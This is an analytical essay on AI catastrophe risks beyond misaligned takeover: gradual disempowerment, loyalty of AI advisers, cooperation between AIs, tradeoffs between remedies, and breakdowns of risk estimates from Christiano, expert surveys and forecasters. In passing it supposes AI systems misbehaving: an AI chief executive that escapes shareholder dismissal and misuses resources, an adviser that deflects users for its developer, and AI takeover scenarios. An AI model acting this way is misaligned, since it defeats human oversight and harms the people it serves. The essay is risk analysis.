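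Civilisation recovered from the Black Death, which gives some reason for hope. Hendrycks and colleagues put the deaths at 200 million, equivalent to about four billion today. But medieval villages grew most of their own food, whereas modern cities depend on long supply chains. Unlike a natural plague, an attacker could also deliberately strike again while people were trying to rebuild.

If 1,000 people each had a one in 10,000 chance per year of causing a catastrophe, and one in 100 catastrophes led to extinction or permanent collapse, the existential risk would be about 0.1% a year, or about 9.5% over a century if nothing changed. But something almost certainly would change, because 99 out of 100 catastrophes would leave survivors with a very strong reason to tighten controls. They might fail if the attacks kept coming and had already destroyed the governments and laboratories that survivors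 needed.

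## Would aligned AI solve these problems for us?

People could stop many of these failures if they saw them coming and acted in time, and they might do so if they had honest AI advisers more capable than any human expert. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, made this argument in the discussion under *Gradual Disempowerment*. Duvenaud, who co-wrote the paper, later called it an obvious objection that the paper hadn't directly addressed.

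### The case for optimism

Greenblatt expects people to ask their AIs what would happen under different ways of running a company or a country, and to reject any that would leave them powerless. Suppose a company's AI chief executive could move faster if shareholders gave up their right to dismiss it. Each shareholder's AI would warn them that they might lose their money for good, and they would vote no. If another company's shareholders said yes and its AI began to misuse their resources, everyone else's advisers would notice, and the courts could step in. Even if nobody stopped that company, it would have taken only part of the economy.

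Shareholders, board members and politicians want to keep their own power, and Greenblatt thinks that would be enough for at least some humans to stay in control, even if people aren't generous or good at coordinating. He also thinks keeping control wouldn't slow their companies down much, because an AI can make every business decision at full speed and still let its owner choose how to spend the profits.

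But most people could still lose control even if some humans keep it, and Greenblatt told a critic that the typical person shouldn't find his argument reassuring. He also finds it "pretty plausible" that conflict during a very fast AI transition would kill more than half of humanity, even leaving misalignment aside. Good advisers may therefore stop machines from taking all power from humans, but do much less to prevent coups and wars.

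### Whose adviser is it?

The argument assumes that each adviser works for the person it advises. In a 2026 interview with Greenblatt, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel compared AI with lawyers, who make their client's case even if they think the client is guilty. He was worried that in Claude's constitution, which describes how the model should behave, Anthropic asks Claude to trust the company more than it trusts users. Greenblatt replied that Anthropic also asks Claude to care about helping people, but he would prefer AI to act as a fiduciary, someone with a duty to represent another person's interests. He said OpenAI's public approach is closer to this, since its models are supposed to follow the operator's wishes within certain limits.

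Greenblatt also said one reason for Anthropic's approach is that some people think it is easier to train a model to be good in general than to represent whoever is using it. He is sceptical, and doesn't think anyone has shown this experimentally.

An AI adviser with mixed loyalties could still give excellent advice on most questions, but it would be less useful to someone campaigning for a law to break up the company that trained it. A co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment* imagined an AI that politely warns its user that people are losing power and that the government needs massive reform. The AI then says it can't advise on anything that might destabilise the government, and offers mental health advice instead.

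Governments might not get clear advice either. Duvenaud imagines a state that deploys a slightly superhuman AI while its factions argue about whether the AI should care more about world peace or the national interest. Each faction tries to edit the AI's instructions. The AI ends up promoting the growth of one power structure, and everybody else permanently loses influence.

### A representative for everyone

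Kulveit concluded in 2025 that giving everyone a loyal AI would help but wouldn't be enough. As an illustration, he imagines that individuals have 60% of the world's ability to pursue goals, companies 20% and states 20%. If individuals get AI, companies and states will presumably get it too, and they can pay for much more of it.

Suppose AI then makes individuals twice as effective, and companies and states ten times as effective. Individuals' new share is

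(60 × 2) / (60 × 2 + 40 × 10) = 23%.

Everyone can do twice as much as before, but individuals have gone from a majority to less than a quarter.

Kulveit expects companies to gain more partly because AI would make it easier to coordinate employees, and Dai thinks the difficulty of doing so limits how large companies grow. Someone who sues a company today faces other humans and may outsmart them. With AI, the company could buy far more computing power than its opponent. Its AIs could also share one strategy, while millions of personal AIs would work for people who want different things.

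Davidson's point that people own the companies applies here too. But the richest owners would probably gain most, because their advisers could use strategies that need a lot of capital. One proposal is for the government to give every citizen an equally powerful AI and let these AIs debate in a giant parliament. That would remove the inequality only if the government also banned stronger private AIs, and people would then have to trust whoever ran the parliament. Kulveit thinks people would still need a state that is committed to empowering its citizens.

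Duvenaud compares people in this situation to monkeys living in a valuable forest beside a human city. Some of the monkeys have humans who sincerely speak up for them, but the city's economy doesn't need monkeys, and companies and the government keep bidding for the forest or taxing it. Eventually even the monkeys with investments have to sell their land, and then they go broke paying rent. However, the monkeys never owned the city, whereas people start out owning nearly everything, so the analogy fits people without property much better than people with it.

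### Seeing the danger and going ahead

A warning is most useful to someone who can act on it without others' cooperation. Governments have had detailed scientific reports on climate change for decades, but their joint response is still too weak, partly because each wants the others to bear more of the cost.

Another critic of Greenblatt described two teams of humans and AIs competing for power. Team A tells its AI to make the team as powerful as possible by the end of the week. Team B tells its AI to do the same, but only in ways that guarantee its humans stay in charge. The critic predicted that team A would survive, but that its humans would lose control of it.

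Greenblatt answered that B might lose very little. If people have already solved alignment, B's AI can seek power just as A's does and still take orders about how to use it, so B has almost an even chance of winning. Suppose instead that B has to pause for a month to make its AI safe, and that this works half the time. Before the pause, B's lead over A is equally likely to be anything from −3 to +3 months. Afterwards the range is −4 to +2, so B has a one in three chance of being ahead. Its chance of winning with a safe AI is

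1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6.

That is a large loss, but B suffers it only once. If B had to pause for a month with every new generation of AI, its chance of being ahead would fall to one in six after two pauses and to zero after three.

The critic expects that even if an AI is aligned, people will keep needing expensive checks to be confident of that, and teams that skip the checks will pull ahead. An aligned AI might also tell its user that it can build a successor that will win the contest but has only a 90% chance of being aligned, and the user might accept. If this happened ten times, the chance that every successor was aligned would be 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, even if every aligned AI had been honest with its user.

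Duvenaud thinks the outcome depends mainly on how difficult it is to coordinate. If it is very difficult, people may "walk into a trap with eyes wide open". He isn't sure whether collective problems get easier or harder as everyone gets smarter together. AI diplomats might end an arms race, or the less sophisticated side might refuse a complicated deal because it fears losing power later.

### Could AI systems work out how to cooperate?

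In a comment on Critch's 2021 post, the AI researcher Vanessa Kosoy suggested that people could leave much of this problem to aligned AI. Critch wanted more research on how AI systems can cooperate. Kosoy argued that people who can align an AI with its user could ask that AI to design a cooperative one, even if the first AI isn't cooperative itself. She found it plausible that cooperation reduces to aligning each AI with its user, but thought the question needed more research.

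Kosoy argued that an uncooperative AI would want to become cooperative if it saw even a small chance that others would do the same. Whether a small chance is enough depends on the risks. Suppose two cooperative AIs gain 10 each, but a cooperative AI loses 2 if it meets an uncooperative one. If p is the chance that the other AI is cooperative, becoming cooperative is worthwhile only if 10p is more than 2(1 − p), so p must be above one in six. If the AI can check the other one before committing, it risks almost nothing, and a much smaller chance is enough. Her argument is therefore much stronger if AIs can reliably inspect one another, which they can't do yet.

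They would also have to divide the gains. Suppose two countries could save $100 billion a year between them by ending an arms race. One wants half of the savings, and the other wants 70% because it was winning the race. Even if both countries' AIs want a deal and neither is lying, there will be no deal if both countries insist on these shares. Greater intelligence may not help, because the two sides could agree on every fact and still disagree about what is fair. It would be easier to agree on a rule for dividing the gains before anyone knows whom it will favour, so developers and governments have a reason to start negotiating before they hand the job to AI.

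An aligned AI might also be good at most things but bad at bargaining. Another participant imagined leaders who trust AI with military decisions because it has done well elsewhere. The AIs sincerely recommend a policy of automatic retaliation, the leaders agree, and something sets off a war nobody wanted. Carl Shulman replied that an AI powerful enough to get this job should be able to forecast the danger. But leaders in a hurry might not check whether it can. In Payne's simulated nuclear crises, the models never made a concession.

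### Help that comes too late

People also need this help while they still have some power. One commenter argued that as long as AI is limited, it will most benefit people who already have skill and money. Someone with little time or expertise would do badly against a corporation's lawyers, even if both sides used AI. Once AI is so good that its user's skill doesn't matter, it can probably do the user's job too, and the user will have lost most of their bargaining power. The commenter asked what a loyal AI could do for them then, besides organising a march on the data centres.

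Another commenter replied that powerful people don't all want the same thing. Politicians and companies compete with one another, and some would use their own AI to resist changes that others wanted. This is a good reply where rivals need votes or public support, but it is much less reassuring for people in a dictatorship.

Developers also get the best AI advisers before the public does. According to Patel, Anthropic's employees had its Mythos model in February 2026, but the public did not get it until about June.

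The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* (2025), says that people could solve alignment and then ask an AI smarter than themselves how to prevent gradual disempowerment. He thinks this could work but wouldn't want it to be the main plan, because people might take irreversible steps before getting the AI's advice. For example, if a company published the weights of a very powerful model, nobody could recall the copies, even if an AI gave good advice a year later.

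### Remedies for different failures

Good advice would help most when people are making a mistake, and less when their interests conflict. The table lists one proposal for each of six kinds of remedy.

| Remedy and failures it addresses | Concrete proposal | Status in late 2026 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative AI research (war, extortion, harmful deals) | Test how AIs of unequal ability bargain before anyone relies on them | Mostly small experiments, such as simulated markets | The same skills could help AIs collude against outsiders |
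| Broad ownership of capital (gradual disempowerment) | Use taxes on AI to give everyone investments, and let them spend only the returns | A proposal, with Norway's oil fund as a partial precedent | A government that doesn't need its citizens could take the investments back |
| Limits on military and government AI (seizure of power) | Require several offices to approve any use of automated force inside the country | A proposal, while US courts have disagreed about the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic | A leader who controls the software could remove the limits |
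| Protection of public reasoning (value drift and lock-in) | Give AI advisers a duty to represent their users | A proposal that Greenblatt thinks OpenAI's public approach comes closer to than Anthropic's | Users may prefer an adviser that flatters them |
| Security (attack outruns defence) | Give defenders the strongest cyber tools first | OpenAI has restricted Astra's most powerful cyber tools | It does little for organisations that can't make repairs, or against biological attacks |
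| Agreements to slow development (war, value erosion) | Set a verified limit on how fast the most capable systems improve | The United States and China have agreed to talks | A country that cheats in secret could gain a large lead |

Axios reported in September 2026 that the U.S. and China had agreed to hold talks on "super intelligence" (*U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*). Talks could lead to a limit on development, but agreeing to talk is a much smaller commitment than agreeing to a limit.

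In *The best approaches for mitigating “the intelligence curse” (or gradual disempowerment)* (2025), Greenblatt proposes "mandatory interoperability" to make AI advisers more loyal to their users. AI companies would have to let outsiders retrain their models, so that other companies could compete to offer versions that served users better, much as several web browsers are built on the same underlying software. The developer could keep the weights private, and a layer of safeguards would block help with biological weapons. A commenter objected that the developer would still keep its profits and have better models than the public. Greenblatt separately proposes that companies release new models more often, which would narrow the gap in models but would not address the objection about profits.

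Taxing AI could also be difficult. Kulveit and colleagues suggest a progressive tax on revenue that AI generates. Mowshowitz thinks governments should try something like this, but asks how they would tell which revenue AI generated once most people work under an AI's direction. A company could pay someone to approve every decision its AI made and call the result human work. A tax on all profits would avoid that problem, though companies might still move to countries with lower taxes.

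### Remedies that get in each other's way

If only one organisation has the most powerful AI, fewer people can misuse it, but that organisation can seize power more easily. Suppose there are n such organisations. Each year, there is a 0.1% chance for each of them that thieves steal its AI and cause a catastrophe. The chance that one of the organisations seizes power is 2.5% if it has no rivals, and falls in proportion to n because rivals can resist. The total risk per year, in per cent, is then roughly

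0.1n + 2.5/n.

The total risk is 2.6% with one organisation, 1% with five and 2.6% again with 25. Nobody knows the real numbers, but better security would make it safer to have more rivals. If it cut the chance of theft to 0.025% for each organisation, the safest number of organisations would rise to ten, and the lowest total risk would fall to 0.5%.

Safeguards against misuse could give developers more power, since a developer that can ban users for dangerous requests could also ban its critics. Greenblatt therefore wants developers to follow a common standard for misuse and to sell access on terms that give them little control over customers. At a minimum, he wants the rules for banning users to be public.

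The best time to release a model also depends on which failure worries people most. Releasing it early gives ordinary people better advice sooner, while delaying it gives defenders time to fix their software. Developers can partly avoid this conflict by releasing a model without its most dangerous abilities, but some of these are hard to separate from useful ones. For example, an AI that can find flaws in its user's software can probably find them in other people's too.

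A slowdown would give people more time to pass laws and spread ownership, but enforcing it would require inspectors with access to every large data centre. A government that controlled the inspectors could exempt its own project and get far ahead of everyone else. Inspectors from several rival countries would make this harder, though each country might also use its own inspectors to steal secrets.

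An AI that is completely loyal to its user would be loyal even to a user planning a coup. Lawyers generally have to represent a guilty client but may not help the client commit a new crime. AI advisers could follow the same rule, but it would offer little protection against a leader who could rewrite the law.

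## How much do these failures add to the overall risk?

Forecasters often give one probability that AI will cause a disaster, which doesn't show how much risk would remain if every system did what its users wanted. Christiano published a more detailed set of guesses in 2023. He put a 46% chance on humanity irreversibly ruining its future within ten years of building AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete, and attributed slightly more than half of that to something other than AI takeover.

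### Christiano's estimates

Christiano put the chance of AI takeover at 22%. This includes a 15% chance that AI systems built by humans take over, and a 7% chance that those systems don't take over but build smarter ones that eventually do. He gave another 9% to most people dying in other ways, such as a more destructive war or terrorism, and a further 15% to other irreversible failures during a period of very fast change, such as people driving themselves crazy, creating a permanent dystopia or making unwise commitments.

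| | Most people die within ten years | Most people survive the ten years | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | 11% | 11% | 22% |
| War, terrorism and other causes of mass death | 9% | – | 9% |
| Other irreversible failures | – | 15% | 15% |
| Total | 20% | 26% | 46% |

So a forecaster who fully agreed with Christiano would report 20% if they counted only mass deaths, or 22% if they counted only takeover. Christiano also wouldn't attribute all of the 46% risk to AI, since some of it comes from other dangers that AI only speeds up.

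Christiano warned readers not to rely on these figures, and said that he might answer 50% one day and 33% or 66% on another. Only the 15% for takeover by human-built AI had much to do with his job. He had thought about the rest "a bit in passing", including the 24 percentage points of his total that come from failures alignment leaves open. He didn't recommend deferring to him on the 15%, and was firmer about not deferring to him on the other figures.

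### What would remain if takeover were prevented?

Without the risk of takeover, the remaining risk would probably be higher than 24% (46 minus 22), because a world saved from takeover could still have a nuclear war or a permanent dictatorship. Statisticians call these competing risks. Similarly, if heart disease were cured, some heart patients would later die of cancer.

In Christiano's estimates, 78% of worlds avoid takeover, and the other failures ruin 24 of those 78, or about 31%. If the 22 rescued worlds failed at the same rate, about 7 of them would be ruined anyway. The remaining risk would be

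24 + 22 × (24/78) ≈ 31%.

Preventing takeover would therefore lower the total by about 15 points, not 22, though the worlds where takeover was prevented might do better or worse than the rest.

| Share of rescued worlds that fail anyway | Total risk remaining |
|---|---|
| 0% | 24% |
| 10% | 26% |
| 31% | 31% |
| 50% | 35% |

The rate of other catastrophes could be higher or lower in worlds where alignment prevented an AI takeover. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) describes a dilemma in which alignment removes the danger of takeover but gives some humans control of AGI, and adds that plausibly nobody can be trusted with that much power. If so, these worlds would be unusually prone to coups. But people who prevented a takeover might be unusually careful and cooperative, which would also help them avoid wars.

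The calculation also assumes that takeover, if it happens, always comes before any other failure. If takeover and the other failures are instead independent and equally likely to come first, some of the worlds in the 24% would have had a takeover later, and some of the worlds in the 22% would have had a war or a dictatorship later. Preventing takeover would then leave a risk of about 28%, and preventing the other failures would leave about 26%.

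The correction matters much less if takeover is unlikely. For someone who gives takeover 3% and the other failures 8%, the remaining risk is about 8.2%, almost the same as the 8% from simple subtraction.

### Overlap and common causes

Christiano avoided double counting by putting each bad future in one category. Most lists of risks have overlapping categories, so their probabilities can't simply be added. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 about 24 risks over the next five years. It used the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then revise their answers. Assuming organisations and governments carried on as usual, the experts gave 18 of the risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe and the other six at least 5%.

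Adding those minimum figures gives 210%, which is impossible. Treating the risks as independent gives

1 − 0.9¹⁸ × 0.95⁶ ≈ 89%

for at least one catastrophe by late 2030. But they are not independent. "Dangerous capabilities", the likeliest at 21.5%, is a separate entry from "weapons and cyberattacks", although Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that an AI that helps someone make a bioweapon plausibly belongs in both. If every other catastrophe happened only in worlds where dangerous capabilities also caused one, the total would be just 21.5%. The same answers are therefore compatible with any total from about a fifth to near certainty. Sienicki and Sienicki make the general point that nobody can work out the chance of escaping every disaster by multiplying the chances of escaping each one, because the disasters may overlap or share causes.

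Common causes also change which remedies look best. Suppose takeover and a catastrophic war each have a 20% chance of happening. If they are independent, the chance of at least one is 36%. Suppose instead that both can happen only during an AI arms race, that a race is 50% likely, and that each then has an independent 40% chance. The chance of at least one falls to 32%. Solving alignment would still leave a 20% risk of war, but a treaty that prevented the race would remove the whole 32%.

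One disaster can also make another more likely. Sienicki and Sienicki note that people who depend heavily on AI-run institutions may be less protected against a sudden catastrophe, and that a catastrophe could speed up their loss of control. If both happened, a forecaster who had to pick one cause could reasonably pick either.

### Estimates that disagree

One commenter on Christiano's post put the chance that humanity irreversibly ruins its future at 80–90%, higher than Christiano's figure, which the commenter had expected to be closer to 20% than 50%. Another put the chance of takeover at 24%, almost the same as Christiano, but was more sceptical of the other failures because "the world is really robust" and would take active effort to derail.

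The sceptic first set aside 33% for outcomes that fit none of his categories. Within the remaining 67%, he gave misuse a 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe and, if it didn't, AI a 40% chance of taking over before people solved alignment. Multiplying these gives his totals of about 7% for misuse (0.67 × 0.1) and about 24% for takeover (0.67 × 0.9 × 0.4). His disagreement with Christiano is therefore almost entirely about what could go wrong without takeover. Preventing takeover would reduce the risks he named to about 7%, but he would still assign 33% to futures he couldn't describe.

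Duvenaud is much more pessimistic. The summary of his August 2025 interview with Wiblin puts his probability of "doom" by 2100 at 70–80%, and defines doom as the destruction of much of what humanity values. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson seems much less worried that every human could lose power despite aligned AI, but he gives only a ratio of one to ten. If he put extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misalignment at 30%, total disempowerment with aligned AI would be 3%, and his overall risk could still be high. Duvenaud's definition could also include a future in which a few people keep power and everyone else loses what they value.

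A blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog gave a much lower figure for takeover in his review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. He multiplied five probabilities:

- a 90% chance that people build superintelligent agents
- a 30% chance that ordinary training fails to align them
- a 30% chance that better methods fail too
- a 40% chance that no warning makes people shut the project down
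- an 80% chance that the AI is able to kill or disempower everyone.

The product is 2.6%. He thinks the chance that AI causes extinction or permanent disempowerment in other ways is roughly 8%, about three times as high.

In a reply, *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that multiplying the probabilities of a disaster's stages can hide failures that go together, as well as other paths to the same disaster. Bentham's Bulldog says each of his figures is already conditional on the earlier safeguards failing. But if ordinary training fails, that is evidence that alignment is hard, so better methods may be more likely to fail too. Raising the probability that they fail from 30% to 60% doubles the overall estimate from 2.6% to 5.2%. This doesn't show that 2.6% is wrong, but a small number obtained this way can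 depend heavily on each step.

### Expert surveys

Few surveys ask experts to divide existential risk among its causes. The best-known is Clarke, Carlier and Schuett's *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (2021). In August 2020 they wrote to 135 researchers in AI safety and governance, and 75 replied. Respondents assumed that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and estimated how likely each of five scenarios was to be the cause. Three of the scenarios involved misaligned AI, one involved war, and one deliberate misuse.

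The median answer for each of the five named scenarios was between 10% and 12.5%, and the median for "other scenarios" was 20%. But for each scenario, at least one researcher gave a probability of 70% or more. The median for the three misalignment scenarios together was 50%, which is more than the sum of their separate medians because the median researcher wasn't the same person for every question. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett acknowledged that their scenarios were not cleanly separate. The survey is now mainly of historical interest, but it shows that even before ChatGPT, many specialists thought a catastrophe could well come from something other than misaligned AI.

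In February 2026, *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* asked people attending a summit on existential risk for the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 who let the organisers share their answers, the median was 25% and the mean 34%, and answers ranged from 5% to 95%. The organisers didn't ask for separate probabilities by cause, but they did ask where the field should direct more or fewer resources. Of the 59, 43 wanted more for preventing humans from taking over with AI. On average, the 59 leaned slightly towards fewer resources for work on takeover by misaligned AI, although those who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards more.

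The question was about what to change from the current allocation, so their answers don't mean they think a human coup is more likely than an AI takeover. One person said they had based their answers mainly on which problems seemed most neglected. A critic pointed out that the organisers had recommended reading that promoted work on human takeovers. An organiser replied that many people had probably answered before reading it, and that attendees themselves had voted strongly for several of these essays.

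*Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports experts' estimates of the chance of a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. If AI progress is rapid up to 2030, the median expert puts the chance of an AI-related catastrophe of this size by 2100 at 10%, and the chance of one from any cause at 15%. If progress is slow, the median estimate for an AI-related one is 2%. The median expert attributes about two thirds of the total risk to AI in the rapid case and 30% in the slow one. Experts who gave AI a larger share said it was becoming so involved in every other danger that they could hardly imagine a catastrophe in which it played no part.

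A peaceful dictatorship wouldn't count in that forecast, because it wouldn't kill a tenth of humanity. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked experts about authoritarian rule. Two of the ten largest economies, China and Russia, are now authoritarian. The median expert gives a roughly 25% chance that, if AI progress is rapid, two or more of the other eight will become authoritarian by 2040. A country can become authoritarian and later recover, so this isn't an estimate of existential risk either. But it suggests that experts take seriously a risk that death counts leave out.

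The table compares estimates of total risk from people and groups with very different definitions. The figure for Bentham's Bulldog adds his two estimates.

| Who | What counts | Period | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano, 2023 | Humanity irreversibly ruins its future | Within ten years of powerful AI | 46% |
| Commenter who was more pessimistic, 2023 | The same | The same | 80–90% |
| Commenter who thinks the world is robust, 2023 | Takeover or an existential catastrophe from misuse | No end date | 31%, plus 33% unclassified |
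| Duvenaud, 2025 | Destruction of much of what humanity values | By 2100 | 70–80% |
| Bentham's Bulldog, reviewing a 2025 book | AI causes extinction or permanent disempowerment | "Near future" for routes other than misalignment | about 11% |
| AI safety leaders, February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | Before 2100 | median 25% |
| Forecasting Research Institute experts, mid-2026 | An AI-related catastrophe kills over 10% of people | By 2100, if progress is rapid | median 10% |

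### Why the numbers are weak

There is no record of past AI catastrophes to check these estimates against. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that Geoffrey Hinton, who helped develop modern machine learning, puts the risk at 10–20%, but said that anyone who gives such a number "is really just making a wild guess". It also gives estimates of 10–25% from Anthropic's Dario Amodei and 99.99% from the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy. In an earlier forecasting tournament, estimates of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 ranged from less than one in a million to 37%, even after leaving out the highest and lowest 5%.

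Some of this disagreement comes from defining terms differently. One of the safety leaders didn't count it as disempowerment if AI ran the world but human preferences, after reflection, still had a major influence. Another put extinction below 10% but thought permanent disempowerment quite likely, and not necessarily bad. A reader of Christiano's post described a dictatorship that lasts a thousand years and then ends. A forecaster who sorts futures into good and irreversibly bad can't classify this future, or one that avoids catastrophe but loses most of its potential value.

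Estimates of the risk also depend on who is asked. Summits on existential risk attract people who already think the risk is high. In the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI, between 38% and 51% of 2,778 researchers gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction, depending on the wording of the question. A team at University College London instead asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question about what worried them. According to Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, the answers were very different from the extinction warnings in headlines. But a researcher can worry most about a current problem and still give extinction a 10% chance.

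Experts answering open questions can also name causes of risk that a single number would leave out. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), one expert said the biggest misconception about catastrophic risk was that it comes from rogue AI rather than "slow structural harms to society that accumulate".

Agreement between estimates can be misleading too. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports the answer AI models gave to the main question from the 2023 survey. Those models learned from text that includes many of the human guesses, so their 10% is not much of an independent check. People in the field also read one another's figures. The commenter who thought the world was robust noticed that many of his numbers were close to Christiano's, and took this as a sign of how uninformative such numbers are.

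### Where should the effort go?

An estimate of risk usually includes the effort people are expected to make, so a low number can be a reason to keep working. Christiano's 15% for takeover by human-built AI assumes realistic attempts to prevent it. With no effort, he said, it would be more like 50%. The risk would therefore rise if everyone took the 15% as a reason to turn to preventing coups and wars instead. Saeri and colleagues published estimates for many other failures, both with practical precautions and with everyone carrying on as usual. Their threshold for a catastrophe, such as a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, is far below an existential one. They estimated that five of their 24 risks had more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe with precautions, compared with 18 without them. Weapons and cyberattacks were among the five, as was the centralisation of power.

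The size of a risk also doesn't tell us how much good the next person or dollar would do. Suppose doubling the work on a problem cuts its risk by a tenth. For takeover, at 22%, that removes 2.2 percentage points, but the net reduction is about 1.5 because some worlds that avoid takeover would fail in other ways. For a coup with a 5% chance, it removes at most 0.5 points. But if takeover already gets ten times as much money, doubling that work costs ten times as much, and money spent on preventing coups could do up to three times as much good per dollar. Every input except the 22% is invented, and changing any of them could reverse the answer.

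One reader of Christiano's post thought working on the risk of people "going crazy" might be a great opportunity, because the risk seemed as large as takeover but far more neglected. Another replied that it would probably be considerably harder to influence, since it would come later, after people had already had help from a huge amount of superhuman AI labour. That is a fair reason to leave some research on persuasion and moral philosophy until better AI can help with it. It is a much weaker reason to delay laws on automated police and armies, which will be harder to pass once a government no longer needs human police and soldiers.

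The estimates are too rough to settle whether takeover should get 40% or 60% of the effort, but anyone who roughly accepts Christiano's figures shouldn't neglect either takeover or the other failures. Even the commenter who thinks the world is robust puts the risk from misuse at about 7%, and few people would ignore a 7% chance of losing everything in any other part of their lives.
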